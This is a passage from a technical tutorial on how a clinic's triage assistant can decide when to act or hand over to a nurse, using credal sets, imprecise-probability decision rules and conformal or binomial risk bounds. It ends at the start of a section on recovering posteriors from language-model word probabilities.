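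A *credal set* contains all the distributions that the evidence leaves open. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote *On Indeterminate Probabilities*. Here the set contains p, r and every mixture of the two, so the *lower probability* of an emergency is 5% and the *upper probability* is 60%.

Such sets can come from several models, as in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026), which uses five differently fine-tuned versions of one language model. They can also come from not knowing how two events are related. If each of two safety checks works 90% of the time, the chance that both work is between 80% and 90%. It would be 81% if their failures were independent, but the two 90% figures don't establish independence.

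The clinic could avoid this problem by averaging p and r, which would give a 32.5% chance of an emergency and an expected utility of about 6.9 for the appointment, so the assistant would book it. But averaging discards information about disagreement. Manchingal and colleagues point out that five models that each favour a different answer can have the same average as five models that are all unsure.

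Averaging can also erase something the models agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two experts who both consider two events independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. In the averaged distribution, each event has a probability of 1/2 and both together have a probability of 5/18, but independence would require 1/4.

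### Five rules for a credal set

The clinic's actions have these expected utilities:

| Action | Under p | Under r | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | 2.55 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Same-day appointment | 7.95 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Self-care advice | 5.1 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Hand over to a nurse | 6 | 6 | 1.95 |

Regret here compares expected utilities instead of the utilities in a single state. Because expected utility is linear between p and r, its lowest and highest values occur at p or r, and so does the largest regret.

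Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of distributions. Minimax regret can also be applied to sets of distributions, as it is to sets of states.

| Rule | What it keeps | Result for the dizzy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Actions whose highest expected utility is at least every other action's lowest | Call, appointment, nurse |
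| Maximality | Actions that no other action beats under every distribution | Call, appointment, nurse |
| E-admissibility | Actions that are best under at least one distribution | Call, appointment |
| Γ-maximin | The action with the highest worst-case expected utility | Nurse |
| Minimax regret | The action with the smallest largest regret | Appointment |

If the credal set contains just one distribution, all five rules reduce to maximizing expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, Γ-maximin becomes max-min over states.

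*Interval dominance* removes only self-care advice, because its expected utility is at most 5.1 and the nurse option's is at least 6. The call can reach 7.0 and the appointment 7.95, so both remain options.

*Maximality*, which Troffaes takes from the statistician Peter Walley, compares actions in pairs under the same distribution. It gives the same result as interval dominance here but is generally stricter. If we added a video consultation that scored 4.5 in s1, 8 in s2 and 6 in s3, it would average about 7.03 under p and 5.7 under r. The appointment beats it under both, and therefore under every mixture of the two, so maximality would drop it. Interval dominance would keep it because 7.03 is above the nurse's 6.

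Interval dominance is fast to compute because it needs only the lowest and highest expected utility of each action. With 50 candidate actions, that takes 100 calculations, compared with 2,450 for maximality. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter before a stricter rule, which seems sensible for an agent that generates long lists of possible actions.

*E-admissibility*, which Levi championed, also rules out handing over to the nurse. Within this credal set, the appointment beats the nurse whenever the chance of an emergency is below about 55%, and the call beats the nurse whenever it is above about 48%. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two is always better than the nurse. The nurse would need to score about 6.2 to be the best choice at any probability in the set, and then only when the chance of an emergency was about even.

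*Γ-maximin*, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, picks the nurse because 6 is above the appointment's worst case of 5.8. This rule does not account for how much better the appointment would be if p were correct. *Minimax regret* picks the appointment because it is never more than 1.2 points below the best action, while the nurse is 1.95 points below the best action under p.

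### Which rule sends the case to the nurse

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can all leave several actions, so the clinic needs a policy for what to do when that happens. Manchingal and colleagues' system commits to an answer only when one remains, and otherwise presents all the remaining answers. If the clinic combined a similar policy with E-admissibility, the assistant could not choose between the ambulance and the appointment and would pass the case to the nurse, which would be odd because E-admissibility had already ruled out the nurse.

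Levi avoids this by adding another test that reflects the decision maker's values. If that test selects the remaining action with the highest worst-case expected utility, the assistant books the appointment, which has a worst case of 5.8, compared with 2.55 for the call. It also books the appointment under minimax regret, but escalates under Γ-maximin.

Troffaes argues against choosing options like the nurse. In his example, a coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and one option gives 2.35 whatever happens. Γ-maximin picks that option, but choosing randomly between two others, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, gives 2.40 on average whichever way the coin lands. Similarly, in the clinic, calling an ambulance with probability 25% and booking an appointment with probability 75% has an expected utility of 6.6 under p and 6.1 under r, both above the nurse's 6.

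But the argument is weaker in the clinic. In a true emergency, this lottery averages 5.5 points, which is worse than the nurse. It would also be hard to explain to a patient that a random draw had decided against an ambulance.

A better reason to doubt the handover is that small changes in the inputs would reverse it. Γ-maximin would book the appointment if the upper probability of an emergency were 54% instead of 60%, or if the nurse's score fell below 5.8. Minimax regret is less sensitive in this case, since it would choose a handover only if the nurse scored more than 6.75. A clinic that uses Γ-maximin should therefore check whether small changes in the credal set or the utilities would change its decisions.

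The rules agree much more when a mistake would be catastrophic. If an appointment again scored −1,000 in an emergency, all five rules would drop it, and both Γ-maximin and minimax regret would choose the nurse. Every distribution in this credal set gives an emergency at least a 5% chance, so the −1,000 always lowers the appointment's expected score, whereas a plausible set can leave s1 out.

### A threshold for a declared error cost

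For questions with a right and a wrong answer, Γ-maximin reduces to a single threshold. Let a right answer have utility 1, a wrong answer −κ and abstaining 0, where κ (kappa) is the cost of an error. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected utility is

q − κ(1 − q) = (1 + κ)q − κ.

This rises with q, so its lowest value over the credal set comes from the answer's lower probability. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when (1 + κ) times the lower probability is at least κ, which gives

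lower probability ≥ κ / (1 + κ).

If several answers pass the threshold, Γ-maximin picks the one with the highest lower probability. The threshold is 50% when the loss from an error equals the gain from a right answer (κ = 1), 90% when the loss is nine times the gain, and 99% when it is 99 times the gain. This is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + κ) and with the lower probability in place of the single probability. For the dizzy patient at κ = 1, an assistant using p alone would name a drug side effect, because its probability is 55%. Its lower probability over the credal set is 30%, so an assistant using Γ-maximin abstains.

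Giving abstention a utility of 0 treats it as worthless. If a handover has utility h instead, the threshold for answering becomes (κ + h)/(1 + κ). With κ = 9 and a handover to a nurse worth 0.5, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. A system should therefore be more willing to hand over when the fallback is better.

Manchingal and colleagues offer this threshold as an option for users who can put a number on how bad an error would be. Their main rule doesn't need that number. It applies interval dominance directly to the answers' probabilities, committing to an answer when its lower probability exceeds every other answer's upper probability. However, it can commit to an answer that is probably wrong. If one diagnosis has a probability between 30% and 40% and four others each have between 10% and 20%, the rule chooses the first, although the chance that it is wrong is at least 60%. For anything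 with serious consequences, the clinic should use the threshold instead.

### Should probabilities be sharp?

Many philosophers think that a rational agent can have a range of probabilities for a single claim, even with unlimited computing power. Levi wrote that "it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgment". Walley held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence.

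The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with two coins, one known to be fair and one with an unknown bias. An agent with sharp probabilities might assign heads a probability of 50% for both. An agent with a credal set can assign 50% for the fair coin and the full range from 0% to 100% for the other, which reflects how little evidence there is about that coin.

Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both choices best, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. Γ-maximin produces both choices because it compares the lowest possible probability of winning each bet, which is 1/3 for red and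 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

Defenders of sharp probabilities reply that an agent can give both coins a 50% chance of heads and still represent how little evidence it has about the unknown coin, by how far its probability would move. After a hundred tosses of a fair coin, one more head hardly changes the 50%, but one head from the unknown coin could change it a lot. For the clinic, this sensitivity to new evidence would be a reason to ask the patient another question, but not a reason to prefer the nurse if no more evidence were available.

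Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, goes further and argues that perfectly rational agents always have sharp probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets, one after the other, on whether it will rain:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. Suppose the agent's probability of rain is anywhere from 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected gain could be as low as −$5, and Bet B's as low as −$7.50. An agent that applied Γ-maximin to each bet separately would refuse both. E-admissibility would allow the agent to refuse each one.

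Elga objects to the obvious repair, acting on the midpoint of the range (45% here), because the agent would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. That restores the precision the range was meant to avoid. He also rejects rules that forbid refusing Bet B only if the agent has already refused Bet A, because Bet B offers the same payoffs either way if the agent cares only about money.

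In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend Γ-maximin, the rule of maximizing the minimum expected utility, against this argument. An agent following the rule avoids refusing both bets if it looks ahead and considers its total winnings. Once it has taken Bet A, it would also take Bet B, because doing so turns a total that might average −$5 into a certain $5. If it refused Bet A, it would refuse Bet B too and end with $0. Knowing this at the start, the agent takes both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both.

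Others question Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that the problem disappears if imprecise probabilities are a form of vagueness, like the lack of an exact height at which a person counts as tall.

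Elga's argument seems to be a weak objection to using credal sets in the clinic. It concerns perfectly rational agents, and he notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule could instead guide imperfectly rational ones, in which case his argument does not count against it. The argument does show a danger for a system that decides each case separately. If several decisions depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a batch of tablets is faulty, the clinic should evaluate them together.

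### When a probe widens the range

With credal sets, asking a question can leave a system less able to decide, even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose the dizzy patient is known to have a 50% chance of s1 and a 50% chance of s2. The call and the appointment then each have an expected utility of 6.5, so either is better than the nurse.

The assistant now consults a symptom checker whose accuracy is the same for both states but could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. If the checker reports an emergency, the chance of one is between 35% and 90%, and the worst-case expected utility is 5.45 for the call and 4.5 for the appointment. If it reports no emergency, the chance of one is between 10% and 65%, and the worst-case expected utility is 3.7 for the call and 5.75 for the appointment. Γ-maximin therefore picks the nurse after either report, although the assistant would have acted alone without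 the checker.

This is a case of *dilation*, in which new evidence widens the range of probabilities. A sharp agent never expects to lose by receiving free information that it can use or ignore, but this result can fail for credal sets because of dilation. The clinic can avoid the problem by testing the checker's accuracy before relying on it, or by not consulting it.

Starting from total ignorance causes the opposite difficulty. If the credal set initially allows any chance of an emergency from 0% to 100%, ordinary updating on inconclusive evidence leaves that range unchanged. Walley answered that a range only slightly narrower than total ignorance can still lead to useful conclusions. So an assistant meant to learn from evidence needs to exclude some extreme probabilities at the start, and someone has to justify those limits.

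### Letting the stakes set the size of the credal set

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that when the stakes are higher, a judgement should have to hold across a larger set of probability distributions. The agent has a series of these sets, called credal sets, each contained in the next, and is more confident in a judgement that holds throughout a larger set.

For the dizzy patient, the small set might contain mixtures that give r a weight of at most 20%. The chance of an emergency is then between 5% and 16%, and the appointment's expected utility is at least 7.52, so the assistant books it. The large set contains every mixture up to r itself, and under Γ-maximin the assistant sends the case to the nurse. In a similar, earlier proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which Elga describes, each distribution has a degree of reliability, and the worst-case rule applies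 only to those that are reliable enough.

Utilities already reflect the stakes, so enlarging the set for high stakes could count the same danger twice. For example, a missed stroke is worse for a patient who lives far from a hospital, so the appointment should already score lower for that patient in s1. A defender could answer that utilities measure how bad a mistake would be, while the size of the set determines how well supported the probabilities must be before the system acts alone. That distinction is reasonable, but the clinic would still have to decide which set to use for which stakes.

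Pareschi (2026), in *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction*, also distinguishes between an explanation being plausible and being ready to act on. His logic gives each explanation a score, which is not a probability, and people set the threshold for committing to it. An explanation can score well above the minimum for plausibility and still fall short of that threshold. In his example, a patient has a 55% chance of one disease and a 45% chance of another, and the treatment for either is harmful if the patient has the other. Treating the more probable disease could be fatal.

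Maximizing expected utility can also lead to waiting here. If the right treatment scored 10, the wrong one −20 and waiting for a test 5, treating the more probable disease would average −3.5. Pareschi concedes the general point, but wants the threshold to be part of the reasoning instead of a loss function applied afterwards. His example is therefore a good argument for stating how bad each error would be, but it doesn't show that the clinic needs anything beyond ordinary probabilities.

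### Conflicting evidence and unfamiliar cases

Abstaining from an answer is different from suspending judgement about the probabilities, so the reasons for abstaining need separate attention. A system following Chow's rule can abstain even when it has a sharp probability, and minimax regret can still select an action when the probabilities are imprecise, as in the example of the dizzy patient's appointment.

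In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) compares abstaining systems with the philosophy of suspended judgement and distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. In *ambiguity abstention*, more than one answer seems likely, as when a tumour's measurements fall in a region where the training data contain both malignant and benign cases. In *outlier abstention*, the case is too unlike the training data, as when a classifier of dog breeds receives a picture of a cat.

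For the dizzy patient, p and r conflict. Each could rest on thousands of records, so the wide range of probabilities for an emergency doesn't mean that evidence is scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased. More records of the same kind may not help. The clinic needs to find out which clinic's patients this patient resembles, or ask a nurse who can examine the patient.

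An unfamiliar case can look much more settled than it is. Suppose a patient became dizzy after a deep-sea dive, and neither clinic had treated a diver before. Both models might give "harmless" a probability of 95%, because most dizziness in the clinics' records was harmless. The credal set would be narrow, and all five rules would recommend self-care advice, as would Chow's rule. The models' agreement would be no evidence that they were right about divers.

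The clinic therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar messages. Schuster notes that such a check can usually work from the inputs alone, so it can run before the model makes any prediction. Detecting ambiguity usually requires the correct labels and often the trained model, so it works better after the prediction.

These checks are *attached* to the predictor, in Schuster's terms. In a *merged* system, the model learns to abstain as one of its outputs. The clinic could train a model on messages that staff had labelled "send to a nurse", and it might pick up signs of trouble that no threshold captures. But if the cost of a handover changed, the clinic might have to relabel messages and retrain the model. With an attached check based on Chow's rule, it would only have to change c.

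## Statistical guarantees: stating a risk bound and testing it

Once the clinic has chosen a rule for when its assistant should act, it still has to find out how often the assistant will be wrong. It can test the assistant on messages whose right response it already knows. The measured error rate depends on which errors the clinic counts and what it divides them by.

### Several error rates from one test

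Suppose the clinic tests the assistant on 1,000 labelled messages. The assistant answers 400, gets 20 of those wrong and passes the other 600 to a nurse. The clinic also records the answers the assistant would have given to those 600, and 80 of them are wrong. If the assistant had answered every message, it would have made 100 errors.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
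| Overall error rate | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Selective risk | 20 / 400 | 5% |
| Would-be errors that escape escalation | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Needless escalation | 520 / 900 | 58% |
| Total error, nurse wrong on 10% | (20 + 60) / 1,000 | 8% |
| Total error, nurse wrong on 15% | (20 + 90) / 1,000 | 11% |

A patient who gets a reply should care about the selective risk of 5%, because that is the chance that the reply is wrong. The overall error rate can be low simply because the assistant rarely answers. The term "coverage" can also mislead, because work on selective prediction often uses it for the answer rate, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does. A coverage of 40% in that sense does not measure how often a plausible set contains the true state.

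The share of would-be errors that escape escalation measures how well the assistant picks out the cases it would get wrong. If it had chosen at random which 400 messages to answer, about 40% of the errors would have escaped, so 20% is a real improvement but far from perfect. In catching the other 80%, the assistant also escalated 520 of the 900 messages it would have answered correctly. These needless escalations make up 87% of the nurse's queue.

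Whether escalation helps patients depends on how often the nurse is wrong. A nurse who is wrong on 10% of the 600 escalated messages makes 60 errors, which brings the total to 80 with the assistant's own 20. A nurse who is wrong on 15% makes 90, for a total of 110, more than the 100 errors the assistant would make alone. The break-even point is 80 errors in 600, or 13.3%. It is higher than the assistant's 10% error rate on all messages because the assistant escalates the harder ones. A nurse who is wrong on 12% of the escalated messages would therefore still cut the total error rate to 9.2%, despite having a higher error rate than the assistant.

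### The conformal threshold

The figures above describe one past sample, while a guarantee has to cover future messages. Split conformal prediction does this for plausible sets by keeping every state whose score is no higher than a threshold. To find the threshold, the clinic sorts its n calibration scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 cases and α = 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st lowest score.

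The formula uses n + 1 because the new message's true state also has a score, which the clinic can't see. Suppose the calibration messages and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Then, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is r/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

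The formula also sets a minimum sample size. With 18 calibration cases and α = 5%, the rank is 19 but there are only 18 scores, so the clinic has no valid threshold and has to keep every state. With 19 cases, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score and the assistant can exclude states. In general, the clinic needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 99 for α = 1% and 999 for α = 0.1%.

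In SafeCommit, Akewar and Ranjan cap the rank at n, so their formula returns the highest score even when there are too few cases to guarantee the target coverage. With ten cases and α = 5%, that score guarantees only 10/11 coverage, or about 91%, instead of the required 95%. A developer with fewer than 19 cases should keep every state instead of using the highest score.

Even with 19 cases, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. The clinic has only one set, and its highest score may happen to be low. If all 19 scores fall within the lowest 95% of scores in the population, the threshold covers less than 95% of future messages. The chance of this is 0.95^19, or about 38%. The chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 14%.

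With more cases, the shortfalls become smaller but not much rarer. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) calculates that with 500 cases and α = 10%, the actual miss rate has a 48% chance of being above 10%. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, 1,000 cases typically give coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. That may be close enough for a film recommender, but a clinic accountable for one particular threshold would probably want a stronger guarantee.

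### Limiting the average loss

Conformal prediction treats every miss as equally bad, and it applies only to sets. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other losses. The loss must have a maximum value B, and it must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The clinic picks the least strict threshold at which

n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

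The last term on the left assigns the unseen message the worst possible loss. If the messages are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new message is at most α, again averaged over calibration draws.

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, use this method for a gate that either releases a language model's output or sends it elsewhere, for example to a person. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Making the gate stricter never raises the loss, because it only turns answers into handovers. With 500 calibration messages and α = 2%, the clinic could use the loosest threshold at which the assistant gets no more than 9 of the 500 wrong, because (9 + 1)/501 is just under 2%. Since handovers count as 0, this limits the overall error rate but not the selective risk.

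The formula also requires more calibration data when errors can be more severe. Suppose a missed emergency loses 1,000 points, and the clinic wants the assistant's own mistakes to lose at most 1 point per message on average. With fewer than 999 calibration messages, the term B/(n + 1) is above 1, so the assistant can't act alone at all, even with a perfect record.

The same method can limit the share of would-be errors that escape escalation. The threshold doesn't affect which messages the assistant would get wrong, so the clinic can calibrate on those messages alone. The example has 100 of them. A 20% limit allows at most 19 to escape, because (19 + 1)/101 is below 20% and (20 + 1)/101 is above it. The assistant let 20 escape, so it narrowly fails the test.

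Selective risk is harder to limit because the number of answered messages changes with the threshold. Suppose the assistant answers ten messages and gets one wrong. If a stricter threshold removes five of the correct answers, the selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that when losses can rise like this, its method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum possible loss.

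*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows the difficulty by writing selective risk as an average loss, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a handover α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But a stricter threshold can increase the average loss, because it can replace a right answer with a handover, which has a higher loss.

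The 2022 paper's general fix replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This doesn't work for selective risk, because every message would then have a loss of at least α, the correction term would push the total above α, and the assistant could never answer. The 2026 paper instead proves a bound that depends on the algorithm's stability, roughly how little the outcome changes when the calibration data change slightly.

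### Testing each threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds, and choose the risk level α and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is wrong.
2. For each threshold, assume that the true risk is above α. Use the calibration cases to calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing results this good if that assumption were true.
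3. Reject assumptions using a method that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ.
4. Use any threshold whose assumption has been rejected.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration cases, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. This guarantee applies to selective risk because it does not require the risk to fall as the threshold gets stricter. It does require the calibration cases to be independent draws from the same source as future cases, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

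Suppose the clinic sets both α and δ to 5% and considers three thresholds for the assistant's confidence in its answer. The loosest threshold gives the 400 answers and 20 errors from the earlier example.

| Confidence threshold | Answered | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 150 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 95% | 280 | 6 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 400 | 20 | 56% |

The simplest method for step 3 is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Each p-value must then be at most 1.7%, and only the 95% threshold passes. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead tests the thresholds one at a time, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. If the clinic starts with the strictest threshold, 99% and 95% pass and 90% fails. With either method, the clinic would use the 95% threshold, and the assistant would answer 280 messages instead of 400.

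The clinic has to choose the order before it sees the calibration results. Any order is valid, but if the clinic had started with the 90% threshold, it would have stopped immediately with no threshold to use. It also shouldn't start with a threshold so strict that the assistant hardly answers, because with only 30 answers, even a perfect record has a p-value of 21%.

### Exact binomial bounds and sample sizes

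The p-values in the table come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in m independent cases with the same chance of error. This distribution also gives an upper bound on the error rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) uses the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*. If w of m answered cases are errors, this bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of w or fewer errors is at least δ. *COIN* loosens the threshold as long as the bound stays at or below α, which amounts to fixed-sequence testing.

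For 20 errors in 400 answers, the upper bound with 95% confidence is 7.2%. The clinic observed a selective risk of 5%, but it can't claim that the true figure is 5% or less. It could claim that only if it had found at most 12 errors in the 400 answers, an observed rate of 3%.

If the true error rate is R, the chance of seeing no errors in m answers is (1 − R)^m. The clinic needs this chance to be 5% or less, which for R = 5% requires at least 59 answers.

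| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error | Labelled messages for the no-error case, at a 40% answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 148 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,488 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about ten times as many answers. A single error raises the requirement by more than half.

The 59 cases also show the difference between a guarantee that holds on average and confidence in one particular threshold. In conformal prediction, setting the threshold at the highest of 19 calibration scores gives 95% coverage on average. Setting it at the highest of 59 gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 scores fall within the lowest 95% of the population is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. For a clinic that will calibrate once and then rely on the result, labelling another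 40 messages seems well worth the effort.

Only answered messages count towards these sample sizes, so an assistant that rarely answers is hard to test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a simpler and looser formula, in which the observed selective risk over m answers differs from the true risk by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). At 95% confidence, the margin is about 7 percentage points with 400 answers and 27 points with 25. The answers also have to be independent. If the 59 messages came from the same five patients, they would be much weaker evidence than messages from 59 different people.

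All these calculations assume a sample size fixed in advance. A clinic might add newly labelled messages every week and recalibrate each time. Each week's threshold could have a 90% chance of being valid, but the chance that at least one has failed grows over time. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the usual corrections fail infinitely often if the data keep growing. They derive a larger safety margin that, with probability 1 − δ, holds at every sample size at once.

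Their formulas show how strict each kind of guarantee is. With 500 calibration cases, α = 10% and δ = 10%, a guarantee that holds on average allows the sets to miss the true state in 49 cases. The formula they cite for a fixed sample size allows 32, although an exact binomial calculation would allow about 40. The guarantee for every sample size allows 26, and with fewer than 53 cases its sets exclude nothing. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems in use, with an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often someone checks it.

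| Method | What it limits | Assumption about the cases | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the true state | Exchangeable | On average over calibration draws |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss, if the loss has a maximum and never rises as the threshold gets stricter | Exchangeable | On average over calibration draws |
| Learn then Test | Any risk with a valid p-value, including selective risk | Independent, from the same source | With confidence 1 − δ for the chosen threshold |
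| Exact binomial bound | Error rate at one threshold fixed in advance | Independent, from the same source | With confidence 1 − δ for that threshold |

### When the errors fall on one group

None of these methods guarantees protection for a particular group of patients when applied to all messages together. Plausible sets can have high average coverage and still miss every emergency, and selective risk can be low despite the same kind of failure.

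Suppose 50 of the assistant's 400 answers went to patients who wrote through a translation app, and all 20 errors were among them. The selective risk would be 40% for these patients and zero for everyone else, but the clinic would still report 5%. Being more confident in the 5% wouldn't help, because it is an average over both groups.

The clinic can calibrate each group separately, but this takes much more data. To rule out a 5% error rate in each of ten groups, it would need 59 error-free answers from each group. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, it could allow each bound a 0.5% chance of failure, which raises the requirement to 104 error-free answers per group, or 1,040 in total.

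Someone also has to define the groups beforehand. A clinic that calibrates by age and language may never notice that the assistant does badly with patients who have kidney disease. And the clinic can't keep dividing the groups until each patient has a separate guarantee because, as Angelopoulos and Bates note, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions.

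### Choosing after seeing the results

A statistical guarantee also fails if the clinic uses the same results to choose a system and to bound its error rate. Suppose the clinic tries 20 wordings of the assistant's prompt, tests each on a separate set of 59 answered messages and keeps one that makes no errors. If all 20 versions have a true error rate of 5%, each has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, and the chance that at least one gets it is 63%. The clinic would then wrongly claim 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

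Choosing a threshold by looking at the test data causes the same problem, though the effect may be smaller because the thresholds' results are usually correlated. Learn then Test allows the clinic to choose freely among the thresholds that pass, even using the same data, because δ already covers all of them. It doesn't allow the clinic to add another threshold after seeing one narrowly fail.

The clinic could apply a Bonferroni correction for all 20 wordings, which would require 117 error-free answers for each wording instead of 59. It would usually take less work to pick the best wording on one set of messages and then test only that wording on 59 fresh answers.

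Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, build this separation into their method by splitting the data into three parts. They use the first to train the model and its confidence score, the second to fix the candidate thresholds and the targets, and the third, only once, to test the candidates. If no threshold meets the targets, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible. This result is useful because a developer might otherwise keep adjusting thresholds until one happened to pass.

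Many choices besides the threshold must be set before calibration. Akewar and Ranjan list the wording of prompts, the weights in the score and the costs of probes. An update to the underlying language model would also change the scores, so the clinic should then recalibrate even if its own code stayed the same.

### Stopping after a question

An assistant that asks the patient questions can have a similar problem within a single conversation, because sometimes it can act only after wrongly ruling out the true state.

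Suppose the patient is having a stroke, and their answers never rule out a harmless cause. While the set contains both the emergency and the harmless cause, no action passes, so the assistant keeps asking. Each new set has a 5% chance of wrongly leaving out the emergency, in which case the appointment passes and the assistant books it. The assistant stops only when it makes this mistake, and every further question gives it another chance to do so, so the 5% error rate doesn't apply to the set it acts on.

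SafeCommit's bound assumes coverage when the assistant stops. One way to secure this is to divide α among the questions. If the assistant forms at most three sets, each can have a 1.67% chance of missing the true state, and these add up to 5%. By the rank formula, this requires at least 59 calibration cases.

The clinic could also calibrate whole conversations. It would ask all three questions in every calibration case, record the true state's highest score across the steps, and apply the rank formula to those scores. At least 95% of the time, the true state will be in all three sets, so it will be in whichever one the assistant stops at. This avoids dividing α, but the calibration conversations have to continue past where the assistant would have stopped.

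### What a complete written bound includes

A claim that an assistant has "a 5% risk" leaves out most of what a reader needs. For the clinic, a fuller version based on the 1,000 labelled messages might be:

> Version 3 of the assistant answers alone only when its confidence is above 95%. We fixed its prompt and candidate thresholds before calibration. An answer is wrong if two nurses agree that the patient needed a different level of care. For messages from the same source as our 1,000 calibration messages, we are 95% confident that at most 5% of its answers are wrong and that it answers at least 24% of messages. The bound does not cover the nurses' own decisions or any separate group of patients.

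The minimum answer rate matters because a system can keep its selective risk low by answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu therefore require limits on both selective risk and the answer rate, along with a lower bound on utility that counts the value of answers and the penalty for abstaining. The clinic's statement splits its 5% chance of failure equally between its two limits. The 99% and 95% thresholds still pass fixed-sequence testing for the error limit at 2.5%. The 2.5% for the answer rate is divided among the three thresholds, which is why the clinic can claim a minimum answer rate of only 24% when it observed 28%.

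If a system works in several stages, the risk statement should give the type of guarantee for each. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) first chooses how many answers to sample from a language model, using a Clopper–Pearson bound to limit the chance that none is acceptable to α. It then filters the samples with conformal risk control, which limits the chance of discarding every acceptable answer to β. It combines these limits into a bound of α + β − αβ on the total risk, with confidence 1 − δ. But conformal risk control guarantees β only on average over calibration draws, so the filter from one particular calibration set could exceed it. To support the stated confidence in the total, the filter would need a high-confidence bound as well.

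A bound based on plausible sets also has to include the chance that the true state was never a candidate. If the assistant can ask questions, the statement should give the maximum number and confirm that coverage holds when it stops asking. To cover the whole service, the clinic would have to add the nurses' error rate on the messages they receive. The statement also needs an expiry condition, such as a new model version or a change in who sends the messages, because the calibration cases would no longer represent incoming messages.

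## Measurement experiments: recovering states from word probabilities

A plausible set built from a language model's word probabilities is useful only if those probabilities carry information about the true state. Researchers have tested this by comparing word probabilities with the correct probability of each state in artificial cases, and by checking how often a model's most probable meaning is right.

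### From phrases to a posterior

A *posterior* is the probability of each state in light of the evidence. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, gives a triage example with three states: urgent, routine and insufficient information. A separate probability model, which doesn't involve the language model, gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This is the *reference posterior*. Two prompts containing the same evidence produce these phrase probabilities:

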